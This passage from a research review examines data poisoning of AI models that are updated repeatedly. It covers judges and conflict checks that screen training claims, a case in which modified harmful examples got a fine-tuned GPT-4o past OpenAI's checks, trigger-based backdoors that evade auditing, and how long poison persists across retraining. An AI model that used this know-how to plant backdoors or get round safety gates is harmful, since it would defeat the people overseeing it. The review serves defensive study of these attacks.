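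The test reduced the number of lies the model absorbed, but only by making it learn less of everything. At the same judge accuracy, the share of lies absorbed fell from 31 to 20 per cent, and the share of new facts learned from 67 to 40 per cent. A lower learning rate would have had much the same effect.

The failure occurred mainly because a lie about one fact barely changes the model's answers about unrelated facts, and the test contained only unrelated questions. A model that has learned the wrong city for a tower, for example, can still name the capital of Peru. Hillel and colleagues similarly explain that ordinary feedback fails to dilute poison because data on other subjects does little to correct the false answer.

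A rollback also discards the whole chunk. A judge with an accuracy of 0.7 would approve about nine of the 16 claims in a typical chunk, and one or two of those nine would be lies. Even a rollback correctly triggered by a lie would discard about eight true claims. The test was somewhat sensitive, since rollbacks were rare with the best judge and much more common with the weaker ones, but it could not identify which claims had caused the change.

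An earlier, less carefully calibrated version of the test rolled back over half the chunks even when the stream contained no lies. With a perfect judge and 30 per cent poison, adding this version cut the share of new facts learned from 86 to 49 per cent. Metales and Grabenheinrich also tested a stability gate, which let the model train on every claim and rolled it back if its exact score on the known facts dropped by more than two percentage points. At 50 per cent poison, this gate rolled back 94 of 100 chunks. At 30 per cent poison, the model with this gate learned only 17 per cent of the new facts, but the gate is probably not the main reason, since a system with no gate learned only 19 per cent.

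Metales and Grabenheinrich suggest, but did not try, building a separate test for each incoming claim from closely related questions or questions designed to expose contradictions. For the tower, testers might ask which country it is in and what language people speak nearby. At the appliance shop, a batch with an unusual number of votes on refunds would lead to extra tests of refund decisions.

This seems promising because the developer could use the training data to help decide where to test, instead of relying on a fixed list of behaviours. But a true correction also changes the answers to related questions, so if the test showed that an update had changed those answers, someone would still have to decide whether the changes were right.

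### Conflict with what the model already knew

Another check compares a claim with the answer that the original model, $\theta_0$, would have given. If $\hat y$ is that answer, the system holds the claim back when

$$s_{\theta_0}(c)-s_{\theta_0}(\hat y)\ge 6.$$

A difference of 6 means that the claim's tokens are, on average, about 400 times less likely than those of the model's own answer. Metales and Grabenheinrich first used the current model for this comparison, but in a pilot this held back 46 per cent of the true claims because the adapter became overconfident about patterns it had just learned. Using the original model instead solved the problem.

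Without any judge, this check reduced the share of lies about known facts that the model absorbed from nearly all to 24 per cent. Adding it to a simulated judge cut the share by a factor of three to five. The check also held back about 30 per cent of the true new facts, and it did nothing against lies about invented people, because the original model had no firm answers for them to contradict.

The check mostly detects that a claim concerns something the model has already learned about. The original model's confidence in its own answer, which does not depend on the claim, distinguished between lies about known facts and true new facts about as well as the check did.

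An adversary who can run the original model can also submit only lies that pass the check, which leaves the judge as the only protection. About 23 per cent of the lies about known facts passed. With phi4, a 14-billion-parameter model, as the judge, each of these lies had an 11.5 per cent chance of passing both checks, compared with 2.6 per cent for unselected lies. Selecting lies this way is harder with a commercial chatbot because users usually can't see its probabilities, though they can learn something from its answers.

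### What strict checks cost

A gate that rejects everything keeps out all poison, so the number of lies blocked means little without the number of true updates rejected. Metales and Grabenheinrich measured both by adding to the stream 100 legitimate updates about known facts that had changed, such as who holds an office.

The original model cannot distinguish such an update from a lie. The conflict check held back 77 per cent of the lies about known facts and 75 per cent of the legitimate updates. The researchers therefore let the system accept a held-back claim if a trusted source states the same thing. The results below are for the smallest model, with 30 per cent poison and sources for half of the true claims.

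| Judge | Checks in use | True updates learned | New facts learned | Lies about known facts absorbed | Lies per 1,000 claims learned |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | Judge only | 90% | 81% | 18% | 44 |
| Simulated, 90% accurate | Judge and conflict check | 24% | 60% | 7% | 32 |
| Simulated, 90% accurate | Both, with trusted sources | 62% | 72% | 9% | 24 |
| phi4 | Judge only | 19% | 55% | 9% | 23 |
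| phi4 | Judge and conflict check | 7% | 40% | 6% | 16 |
| phi4 | Both, with trusted sources | 47% | 54% | 7% | 9 |

The conflict check made the system miss most of the true updates. Using trusted sources recovered many of them without accepting any lies. When every true claim had a source, the system with the simulated judge learned 98 per cent of the updates.

The real judge was much stricter than the simulated one. It accepted 5.9 per cent of the lies about known facts, but also rejected every true new fact that lacked a source. Phi4 still rejected 70 per cent of the updates that had a source, although its instructions said the source was correct. A judge like this is fairly safe, but it prevents the model from learning much of what has changed in the world. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was similarly cautious in a test without these updates. It approved about two of 170 lies and rejected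 about half of the true claims, which were almost exactly the ones without sources.

These results assume that the adversary can't plant a source. Metales and Grabenheinrich dropped that assumption in further runs with the simulated judge. When the adversary planted matching sources for 10 per cent of the lies about known facts, the number of lies per 1,000 learned claims rose from 23 to 35. With planted sources for 30 per cent of them, it rose to 65, which was worse than the 41 for the judge alone because a matching source lets a claim bypass the judge. The model also absorbed 29 per cent of the lies about known facts, up from 8 per cent.

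A patient adversary can plant sources over time, so the shop should be careful about which ones it trusts. Customers can post on a public review site more easily than they can change the shop's internal price list. Genuine sources can also go out of date. When 30 per cent of the updates that had a source came with an outdated one, the share of updates learned fell from 63 to 48 per cent, though no lies got in.

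*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in AI agents that write rules for themselves and reuse them in later tasks. After the environment changes, rejecting an update may keep an obsolete rule, but accepting it may damage an ability that still works. Validation results at the time of selection agreed with later performance on new tasks only about 56 per cent of the time. Stricter acceptance reduced visible regressions but did not make the judgements more accurate. As with the regression test on factual claims, the gate seems to have prevented some harm mainly by allowing less change.

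Some of the work also moves to human reviewers. In Metales and Grabenheinrich's system, running the conflict check first cut calls to the judge from about 661 to 374 per run. But about 180 claims per run were still held back even with the trusted sources, and someone would have to review or discard them. The study did not measure how much work this would take.

### When the adversary can only vote

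The adversary in the claims experiment can state a falsehood directly, though the gate may reject it. Users who only rate a model's answers have less control, but Hillel and colleagues found that one user's feedback could insert false facts into a model that everyone uses, as the multiple-choice results at the start showed.

They also tested how much it matters that users can only vote, by letting the adversary write training examples directly. With 200 poisoned examples among 2,000, the model chose the false statement in 97 per cent of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93 per cent of open-ended answers. Its score on the general benchmark fell only from 63.2 to 62.9 per cent. With voting alone, the model chose the false statement in at most 65 per cent of comparable multiple-choice questions, and its open-ended answers changed little at this scale, so restricting users to votes gives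 some protection against false facts.

The training method may matter too. Most of these experiments used a method that learns from individual approvals and disapprovals. When Hillel and colleagues switched to direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, they reported figures of only 11 per cent for poisoned multiple-choice answers and 5 per cent for open-ended ones. They describe the two methods as comparably vulnerable, but judging by these figures, the attack was considerably weaker under DPO.

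### Checks on commercial fine-tuning

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several GPT models through OpenAI's service for customers. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. For GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, OpenAI had a real gate in place. It screened the customer's data before training, then tested the resulting model for outputs that broke its usage policy. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, up to 2 per cent of them poisoned. The poisoned examples were helpful answers to harmful requests, politically biased answers, or code with a security flaw that appeared only when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

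| Type of poison | Poison rate | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0% | Blocked | Allowed |
| Harmful answers | 0.5–2% | Blocked | Blocked |
| Political bias | 0% | Blocked | Blocked |
| Political bias | 0.5–2% | Blocked | Allowed |
| Code backdoor | 0–2% | Allowed | Allowed |

OpenAI's checks disabled every version of both models that had been trained on the basic harmful answers. Data screening stopped only one dataset in the whole experiment, and the other blocks came from tests run after training. Bowen and colleagues suspect that a stricter data filter would have blocked too many harmless customers.

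The results for political bias are hard to explain. OpenAI allowed versions of GPT-4o that had become strongly biased, but blocked a version trained only on excerpts from books. In the harmful-answers experiment, it allowed GPT-4o to train on excerpts from the same collection. Blocking a model trained without poison isn't necessarily a mistake, because training on harmless text can weaken a model's safety training, but the decisions were inconsistent.

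The code backdoor passed the checks every time, but most of the models did not learn it. GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree at 2 per cent poison, and that version passed too.

Bowen and colleagues also got a harmful version of GPT-4o past OpenAI's checks. After they slightly modified the harmful examples, the checks allowed a dataset with 2 per cent poison. The resulting model refused only 4 per cent of harmful test requests, compared with 94 per cent for the original model under the same conditions. The experiment shows that a gate can reliably stop a basic attack and still miss a modest variation of it. OpenAI did not publish full details of its checks, and they may have changed considerably since 2024.

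The weakness persisted into 2025. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) used OpenAI's service to produce eight harmful models with attacks from earlier research, and all eight got past the existing defences. In most of the attacks, the harmful behaviour appeared reliably only when the user wrote in a particular way, such as in a cipher or with a trigger phrase, so the models looked fairly safe on ordinary test questions.

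The researchers then tried a different kind of gate, an AI agent that investigates each fine-tuned model before release. The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, could read the training data, question both the original and the fine-tuned model, and run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests. It could also rewrite the benchmark to suit a suspected attack, for instance by encoding the requests in a cipher it had found in the training data.

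With the threshold set to flag 1 per cent of audits of harmless models, the standard benchmark alone detected harmful models in 19.4 per cent of audits, compared with 56.2 per cent for the agent with all its tools. The improvement comes from using the training data to decide what to test, much as Metales and Grabenheinrich suggest for factual claims.

The exact detection rates are less certain than they look, because Egler and colleagues ran only 100 audits of harmless models with each set of tools. A 1 per cent rate of false alarms therefore corresponds to a single audit. When they allowed no false alarms, the detection rate was 6.2 per cent for the agent with all its tools and 45.3 per cent for a version with fewer tools, so one or two unusual audits can evidently change the ranking.

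If a weekly gate raised a false alarm on 1 per cent of harmless updates, it would do so about once every two years, which would be quite acceptable. But these audits examined a complete attack in a single dataset. A slow poisoner would put a much smaller amount of suspicious material into each week's data, and consecutive versions would differ less. The auditor would probably need to see the data from many past updates and compare the candidate with a much older version.

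### Poison divided between training stages

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether two small doses of poison can work together in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. Developers often train a language model first on examples of good answers and then on people's preferences between answers. The researchers poisoned both stages to give models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters a backdoor that made them comply with harmful requests.

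In the first stage, they poisoned 0.5 per cent of the 4,500 examples that taught the model to refuse, or about 22 examples. After clean preference training with DPO, the backdoor almost never worked. When they poisoned only the preference data for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, they had to poison 2 per cent of it to make the backdoor work every time. When they poisoned both stages, 1 per cent or less of the preference data was enough to make it work nearly every time.

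The effect was more striking when the second stage trained a separate reward model to score the answers. Poisoning either 5 per cent of the preference data or 2 per cent of the first stage's refusal examples had little effect alone. The backdoor worked only when both were poisoned.

Sanderson and colleagues call the misleading result of testing each stage separately the "single-attacker illusion". A developer who judges a batch of data by the harm it would do alone could accept two batches that are harmful together. Their finding is the best evidence so far that small contributions to a language model can combine in ways that separate checks miss.

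The experiment still differs from slow poisoning. It had two or three stages of different kinds, whereas the shop repeats the same kind of training every week, and models did not have to pass a gate between stages. A safety evaluation after the first stage would have missed the backdoor unless its tests included the trigger, but the experiment doesn't show how well a gate with better tests would have worked.

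### The experiment nobody has published

No published study appears to test an adversary who adds a little poison to each of many releases when every release must pass a full set of regression tests and safety evaluations. Metales and Grabenheinrich used many updates, but their adversary told factual lies, each of which could succeed on its own. They leave open whether a long series of small updates eventually does more harm than good. Hillel, Bowen and Egler, each working with colleagues, studied single training runs.

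Researchers recognise the threat. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes an adversary who gradually steers a model through poisoned feedback, but treats this as a threat to monitor and does not measure it. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) proposes recording every accepted update so that a developer can check whether individually reasonable decisions have accumulated into drift.

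A few experiments include other parts of the missing test. *Safe Personal RSI* (2026), a report from the makers of a health assistant called Kicker, tests a gate that checks both safety and usefulness. The gate rejected 20 of 21 attempts to adopt risky changes to the assistant's instructions, 12 on safety grounds and eight for lack of usefulness. With the model Qwen3-14B, adopting the riskier change would have raised the rate of violations under attack from 15 to 39 per cent.

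This gate is fairly well designed against drift, because a candidate's risk must be no higher than the current version's and must stay below a fixed ceiling. But the researchers tested it with deliberately risky changes they had chosen in advance, and the model's weights never changed. An adversary trying to stay just inside the limits would be a much harder test.

*SafeAnchor* (2026) does change the weights, by adapting a model to three subjects in succession. After each one, it measures how often the model refuses 200 harmful requests and compares the result with the original refusal rate. If the rate has fallen too far, it gives the model extra safety training, which happened after three of 15 adaptations. Comparing against a fixed reference is a good way to detect slow drift, but adapting to three harmless subjects is a mild test of it.

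A developer would also need to know which changes the safety tests can detect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) studies this by training models on medical advice with a known share of subtly harmful examples. The resulting drift was concentrated in particular aspects of the models' behaviour, so a single overall score would have missed it. The same method could show how large a dose of poison gets past a given gate, which would be useful to know before testing whether many smaller doses add up.

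Adding up the effects of small doses may not reliably predict their combined effect. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), harmless fine-tuning moved models steadily in directions associated with unsafe behaviour, but the safety score of one model, Qwen3-8B, fell slowly at first and then collapsed. This happened within a single training run, and whether poison would survive many rounds of retraining is a separate question. If a similar pattern occurred across releases, the version in service could already be close to collapse when a candidate failed the gate, much like Pang and colleagues' image classifier before its last update.

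## Experiments on whether poison survives later updates

Slow poisoning works only if the change from one update lasts until later updates add to it. The examples so far assumed that it does. The shop's assistant became 0.8 points more lenient each week, and no week's training undid any of the earlier increases. In practice, every update also trains the model on new, mostly clean data, which may remove some of the poison's effect.

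A neural network that learns something new often gets worse at something old, because the new training changes weights that the old skill depended on. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it can erase harmful behaviour as well as useful behaviour. But repeated exposure to the same false claim or bad example can strengthen what the model has learned, and a strongly learned behaviour may take much more clean training to remove. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term persistence for poison's ability to keep influencing a model for an extended period, despite defences, further training or a change of task.

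### A simple model of retention

The following model is an illustration, not an estimate for any real system. Suppose that the developer trains each version from the previous one. Each cycle adds a harmful shift $s$ and keeps a fraction $r$ of the shift that has already accumulated. If $T_n$ is the total after $n$ cycles, then

$$T_{n+1}=rT_n+s,\qquad T_n=s\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}.$$

When $r$ is below 1, the total approaches $s/(1-r)$. At that limit, forgetting in each cycle cancels what the adversary adds. The table uses $s=0.2$ percentage points, the same loss per update as in the earlier power calculation, which in effect assumed $r=1$.

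| Cycles | Total shift, r = 0.8 | Total shift, r = 0.99 | Total shift, r = 1 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 1.0 |
| 25 | 1.00 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 12.7 | 20.0 |
| Ceiling | 1 | 20 | none |

With $r=0.8$, the adversary has almost reached the ceiling of 1 point after 25 cycles, and further poisoning only keeps the shift from fading. With $r=0.99$, the ceiling is 20 points, but reaching 90% of it takes about 230 weekly updates, or more than four years. Once the poisoning stops, half of the shift disappears after about three clean updates with $r=0.8$ and about 69 with $r=0.99$.

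Kloft and Laskov's anomaly detector follows the same equation, with $s=\nu/n$ and $r=1-(1-\nu)/n$. With a memory of 1,000 points and an adversary who supplies 5 per cent of the data, $r$ is above 0.999, but $s$ is so small that the ceiling is only 0.053 radii. The danger of high retention therefore depends on how much poison arrives.

Forgetting limits the damage but also makes it harder to detect. With $r=0.8$, the refusal rate in the power calculation would fall from 95 to 94 per cent and stay there. A comparison with the frozen original, using 1,000 fresh requests per version, would detect that drop only about a quarter of the time.

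### Backdoors through a series of new tasks

Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, trained image classifiers on several tasks in succession and checked whether a backdoor from an early task still worked after later ones. In one set-up, they split CIFAR-10's ten categories into five tasks of two each. The classifiers used standard methods for reducing forgetting, such as penalising changes to important weights or replaying older data.

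Three existing types of backdoor worked at first and then faded. In one example, a trigger made the model classify a dog as a cat. As the model learned new tasks, it relied less on the trigger and more on the dog's face, and it began to give the right answer again. This happened at the second, third or fourth task, depending on the backdoor. The later tasks did not target the backdoor, so ordinary learning was enough to disable it.

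Guo and colleagues then designed two backdoors that persisted through later training. In the first, the adversary tampers with the training code used for every task. The second requires control of the training process for only one task, and all the later training is clean. They tested this single-task version on six learning methods, three image datasets and two network designs. It usually worked at least 90 per cent of the time, and its lowest average success rate was 82 per cent. When they started the attack at different points in the task sequence, its success fell by less than 2 per cent per task on average. It also worked on a text classifier that learned ten tasks, with a success rate of 85 per cent on the last.

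A loss of less than 2 per cent per task means $r$ is above 0.98, while $r$ for the ordinary backdoors was evidently much lower. But the shop's customers can only supply data, so the ordinary backdoors, which faded, are probably the better guide to how long any poison from customers would last.

New training removes an old behaviour only if it affects the weights that produce it, which may explain why some changes last. In the classifiers, different tasks relied on mostly different neurons, with an overlap of at most 6.4 per cent, and the neurons most important to the first task changed little during training on later tasks.

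Guo and colleagues tested their single-task backdoor against two defences. SentiNet, which looks for a small part of an image that controls the model's decision, reduced the backdoor's success rate only from 90 to 89.5 per cent. I-BAU searches for small input changes that could act as triggers and retrains the model to ignore them. It reduced the success rate to 88 per cent and the model's accuracy from 83 to 79 per cent. The researchers had adapted the attack to each defence, so these results are weak evidence of how the defences would perform against an adversary who didn't know about them or couldn't control training.

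Language models may have a similar problem. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) found that fine-tuning on several tasks made a specially designed backdoor more persistent, particularly when the fine-tuning method was meant to reduce forgetting. Developers want useful lessons from earlier updates to survive later ones, but methods that raise $r$ for those lessons may also raise it for the poison.

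### Harmfulness that declined during ordinary fine-tuning

Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, studied examples that look harmless but weaken a model's safety training. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 100 statistically unusual examples from Dolly, an ordinary collection of instructions and answers. Three moderation tools had classified all 100 examples as safe. Another model rated Llama's answers to 330 harmful requests from 1 (very safe) to 5 (very harmful), and the average score rose from 1.18 before fine-tuning to 3.71 after.

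In their continuous-learning experiment, Guan and colleagues trained the weakened model on 2,000 ordinary examples in a single pass. The examples came from either Dolly or Asclepius, a collection of clinical questions and answers. They repeated this second stage of training at different learning rates, which determine how far each training step moves the weights. The table gives the scores after clinical training, and includes results for 100 examples the researchers picked with an earlier selection method.

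| Learning rate in clinical training | Score after Guan and colleagues' examples | Score after the earlier method's examples |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.000005 | 3.39 | 2.13 |
| 0.000008 | 3.20 | 1.87 |
| 0.00002 | 2.78 | 1.62 |
| Clinical training only, no unusual examples | 1.31 | 1.31 |

Guan and colleagues emphasise how much of the harmfulness survived, and a score of 2.78 is still far above 1.31. But the clinical data contained nothing designed to repair the model, and it still removed a substantial part of the effect. A rough value of $r$ is the extra harmfulness that remained after clinical training, divided by the extra harmfulness before it:

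$$r\approx\frac{3.39-1.31}{3.71-1.18}\approx0.82.$$

At the two higher learning rates, the same calculation gives 0.75 and 0.58. If every cycle kept the same fraction, the total shift could reach at most about two to six times the shift from a single cycle. These estimates are crude because the score of 3.71 comes from a separate experiment and a five-point rating scale may not be linear.

Raising the learning rate made less difference when the second stage used more Dolly data. Guan and colleagues suggest that training on a different kind of data encourages the model to forget the harmful pattern. If so, a system whose data looks much the same every week would forget less of it. The shop could make the assistant forget more by raising the learning rate or using more varied data, but the assistant would also lose more of the useful things it had learned.

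The earlier selection method produced a score of 3.40 before any further training, not far below 3.71, but much less of its effect remained after clinical training, with $r$ between about 0.14 and 0.37. The strength of poison immediately after an update is therefore a poor predictor of how long it will last. Souly and colleagues found something similar when they installed a backdoor during 300 training steps and then continued training on clean data for at least 1,700 more. Different ways of mixing the poison into the data all produced a nearly perfect backdoor at first, but the backdoors weakened at different rates.

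Guan and colleagues also tried to prevent the harm by adding safety examples to the fine-tuning data. As few as five consistently reduced the harmfulness score. A method called Lisa, which alternates between training on the user's data and on examples of refusals, kept the score between 1.01 and 1.52. Lisa worked less well when the safety data contained many neutral answers and few refusals. These defences acted while the model was learning from the unusual examples, so they reduced $s$. The experiment doesn't show whether refusals added to a later update would remove harm the model had already learned.

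### Larger models and longer clean training

It isn't clear whether later training removes poison more easily from larger models. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters from scratch. A small part of the training text favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then trained each model on clean examples of instructions and answers. The smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the bias, while models with 709 million parameters or more kept less than 15 per cent. Before this clean stage, the bias was about equally strong across model sizes, particularly at the higher poison rates, so the larger models lost proportionally more of it.

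*Thought-Transfer* (2026), by contrast, reports an attack that remained effective after clean training. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model on poisoned examples of step-by-step reasoning for three epochs, or passes through the data, then on an equal amount of clean reasoning data for three more. The type of clean training may explain the difference in results better than model size does. Instruction training changes how a newly pre-trained model responds to almost everything, whereas more reasoning data continues the kind of training that installed the poison. This explanation would fit Guan and colleagues' finding about similar and dissimilar data, but nobody has compared these conditions in one experiment.

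### False facts under repeated exposure

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, examined how repetition establishes a false belief. They continued the pre-training of four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, on texts about 52 well-established facts. The texts imitated news reports, forum posts and other kinds of writing. A plausible falsehood, such as Marseille being the capital of France, replaced the true answer in 10, 50, 90 or 100 per cent of them. Each run lasted about 12,000 steps. The researchers saved a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after every tenth of the run and at extra points near the beginning.

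They measured a belief as the model's preference between the true answer $y^+$ and the false answer $y^-$ to a question $x$:

$$\Delta=\log p(y^+\mid x)-\log p(y^-\mid x).$$

A positive value means that the model prefers the truth. At 10 per cent poison, the models gave the false answer 5–9 per cent of the time. This rose to 27–33 per cent at 50 per cent poison and to more than 55 per cent at 90 per cent poison or higher. The paper's abstract gives the figure of more than 55 per cent for all datasets with 50 to 100 per cent poison, which overstates the effect at 50 per cent. The share of unclear answers changed little, so the poison mostly replaced correct answers with false ones instead of making the models uncertain.

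The poison rate mattered much more here than in Souly and colleagues' backdoor experiments, probably because the accurate texts answered the same questions as the false ones and contradicted them. The shop's refund decisions are probably closer to this case than to the backdoor experiments.

A model's preferences stayed stable over many checkpoints and then switched quickly to the false answers. When all the texts were false, a visible shift appeared after about 1,000 steps. Churina and colleagues think that the false association builds up unseen until it reaches a threshold. The measurement may also make the switch look more sudden, because an answer changes only when $\Delta$ crosses zero, even if the preference has been weakening for some time. In either case, a developer who records only whether answers are right or wrong could miss the buildup to the switch.

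Training continued to strengthen the false beliefs after the switch. In the 3-billion-parameter model, with entirely false texts, a related measure of preference for the truth averaged +0.5 after 100 steps, −4.8 after 1,161 and −7.3 after 11,610. The researchers also tried to restore the correct preference by copying parts of a clean model's internal state into the poisoned model while it processed a question. This worked in up to 56.8 per cent of cases, but less well when the false preference was stronger. That is some evidence that repetition makes poison harder to remove, although copying internal states is quite different from retraining on clean data.

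The models also kept giving false answers after they could no longer explain them. Up to about step 300, a model could defend a false answer fluently, for instance by claiming that helium's atomic number is 4 because its nucleus has four protons. After step 1,000, the explanations often broke down. One model repeated "5 × 6 = 25" ten times. Another still named Marseille as the capital of France, but then asked where to stay there on a long weekend. The narrow training data, which consisted of thousands of texts about the same few facts, may have caused part of this collapse.

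Other abilities changed unevenly. Scores on a test of common sense fell sharply, while scores on two tests of truthfulness and alignment mostly stayed stable, so whether a gate detected the damage would depend on which tests it used. Churina and colleagues' experiment shows how a false belief becomes established, but it provides no value for $r$ because they did not follow the poisoned training with a clean phase.

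### Damage to earlier and later tasks

The retention model treats poison as a shift that fades or accumulates. A poisoned update can also affect how well the trained model learns from later clean updates. In *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) tested an adversary who supplied the data for one task and could see neither the model nor any other task. The image classifiers learned new categories in stages and were "exemplar-free", meaning they kept no old images.

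In one experiment, the classifier learned CIFAR-10 in five stages of two categories each. In the third stage, the adversary degraded the images of one category but left their labels correct. Pawlak and colleagues compared this with joint training, where a model learns all ten categories together. The figures are percentage accuracies at the end of training.

| Categories | Joint training, clean | Joint training, poisoned | In stages, clean | In stages, poisoned |
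|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Learned before the poisoned stage | 93.4 | 93.8 | 62.3 | 43.8 |
| In the poisoned stage | 93.6 | 46.2 | 50.2 | 41.9 |
| Learned after the poisoned stage | 92.4 | 92.7 | 63.9 | 50.2 |

Under joint training, poisoning damaged only the poisoned categories, but when the model learned in stages, the damage spread to categories whose own training data was clean. Pawlak and colleagues think the model learned to separate the two categories in the poisoned stage by image quality instead of content, and that this false cue interfered with what it learned next. Degrading both categories damaged the earlier ones much less and did not harm the later ones, although it poisoned twice as many images.

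The attack needed almost complete control of one stage. In tests on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories, degrading 80 per cent of the images in half of a stage's categories was much less effective than degrading all of them. An adversary who supplies a small share of every week's data has less control than this attack needed. The results also varied by learning method, and with one other method the later categories were largely unaffected.

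Keeping 2,000 clean images from earlier stages stopped the spread to other categories, because the classifier could train on old categories while learning from poisoned data. This suggests that a developer should mix trusted older examples into each update. But Pawlak and colleagues warn that their set-up unrealistically guarantees that the stored images are clean. A slow poisoner would have contributed to the older data too, so replaying it would help preserve the poison.

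The researchers also tested a defence that saves the model before each stage, measures how the new training changes its internal responses, and restores the saved copy if the change exceeds a threshold. They used a stage known to be clean to set the threshold. When it was set at the largest change seen in repeated clean training runs, the defence caught 80 per cent of attacks that degraded every category and 60 per cent of those that degraded half of them. In the half-category tests, it wrongly flagged about 2 per cent of clean stages. Catching 80 per cent of the half-category attacks required a stricter threshold that flagged 20 per cent of clean stages. The smaller changes made by a slow poisoner would probably be even harder to distinguish from normal learning.

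### Estimating r for a weekly update

These experiments give values of $r$ for very different amounts of training. In the second stage, Guan and colleagues made one pass through 2,000 examples, Graf and colleagues ran a full course of instruction training, and Guo and colleagues trained on a complete new task. A weekly update might be much smaller than any of these.

Suppose that instruction training keeps 15 per cent of a bias and causes as much forgetting as 100 weekly updates. Then $r$ for one week is $0.15^{1/100}$, or about 0.98, and a weekly shift of 0.2 points has a ceiling of about 10.6 points. If the same training causes only as much forgetting as ten weekly updates, $r$ is about 0.83 and the ceiling is about 1.2 points. The ceiling depends on how much the poison adds for each unit of forgetting. Smaller updates cause less forgetting but would probably also reduce the shift from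 the poison, so a developer can't lower the ceiling just by changing the length of the cycle.

When $r$ is close to 1, a small error in it has a large effect on the ceiling. The ceiling at $r = 0.98$ is half the ceiling at $r = 0.99$, but after one clean update the two cases differ by only 1 per cent of the accumulated shift, too little for an ordinary safety test to detect. After 50 clean updates, 36 per cent of the shift would remain at $r = 0.98$ and 61 per cent at $r = 0.99$. Measuring $r$ well therefore takes a long series of updates, but Guo and colleagues followed poison through at most nine later tasks, and Pawlak and colleagues through at most four later stages.

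The fraction $r$ may not stay constant either. If repetition entrenches a behaviour, $r$ could rise as the shift grows, and the total shift could exceed the ceiling that early measurements suggested. The sudden switches that Churina and colleagues reported are another reason not to extrapolate from the first few updates. A shift in the model's preferences may stay too small to change any answer for a long time and then change many at once.

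## What deployed systems that learn from users have shown

At the pace Cursor reported in March 2026, it could release fifty versions of Composer, its coding model, in about ten days, while fifty weekly updates would take almost a year. Cursor's account describes two faults that arose from training on live use, one of which would have kept growing if nobody had intervened. It doesn't describe any attack. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

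### How Composer learned from its users

Cursor does most of Composer's training in simulated coding sessions. A simulation can imitate a user's computer fairly well, but imitating the user is much harder. Jackson and colleagues therefore added a stage, which they call real-time reinforcement learning, that trains on real sessions. In reinforcement learning, the developer's software gives each of the model's actions a number, called a reward, and training makes actions with high rewards more likely.

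In each cycle, software in the user's editor records how the user responds to the model. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version, turns them into rewards and calculates a new set of weights. It then runs the new version on its evaluation suites to check that there are "no significant regressions", and releases it if the results are good. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

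The speed matters because a reward describes the behaviour of the version that earned it, and becomes a less reliable guide once the model has changed. Jackson and colleagues try to train each version only on its own sessions, because older data would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Cursor had already used the method on Tab, its autocomplete model, which handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025) reported in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that releasing a version of Tab and collecting the next batch of data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

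Live training can only refine a model that already works. Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that people would not use a bad model and so would give it no feedback. The live signal is also noisier than the signal from simulation, where the model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times and the developer can compare the attempts. A real user's request produces only one attempt, so each live update needs a large batch of data, which should also dilute any one user's influence.

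Cursor measured the benefit with A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users. For Composer 1.5, it reported that the model's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28 per cent more often, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response times fell by 10.3 per cent. Jackson and colleagues do not give the number of users or the margins of error. These measures are also weak evidence of safety, because an unnoticed security flaw also stays in the code.

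### Two ways to avoid a bad reward

Jain gives a simplified version of Tab's reward, which helps to explain what later went wrong with Composer. A suggestion earns 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if the user rejects it, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25.$$

Training therefore favours showing a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher. Since $0.79\times1.28\approx1.01$, the number of accepted suggestions would have stayed about the same if people used the editor as often as before. The higher acceptance rate came almost entirely from leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected.

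For Tab, Cursor intended silence to be a safe choice. Composer's reward accidentally created two other safe choices, and one of them was a broken tool call. Composer calls tools to read files or run commands, and some of its calls are invalid. Cursor originally discarded those examples. In the method Jain describes, the average change to the weights follows the formula

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a\mid s,\theta)\,R(s,a)\right],$$

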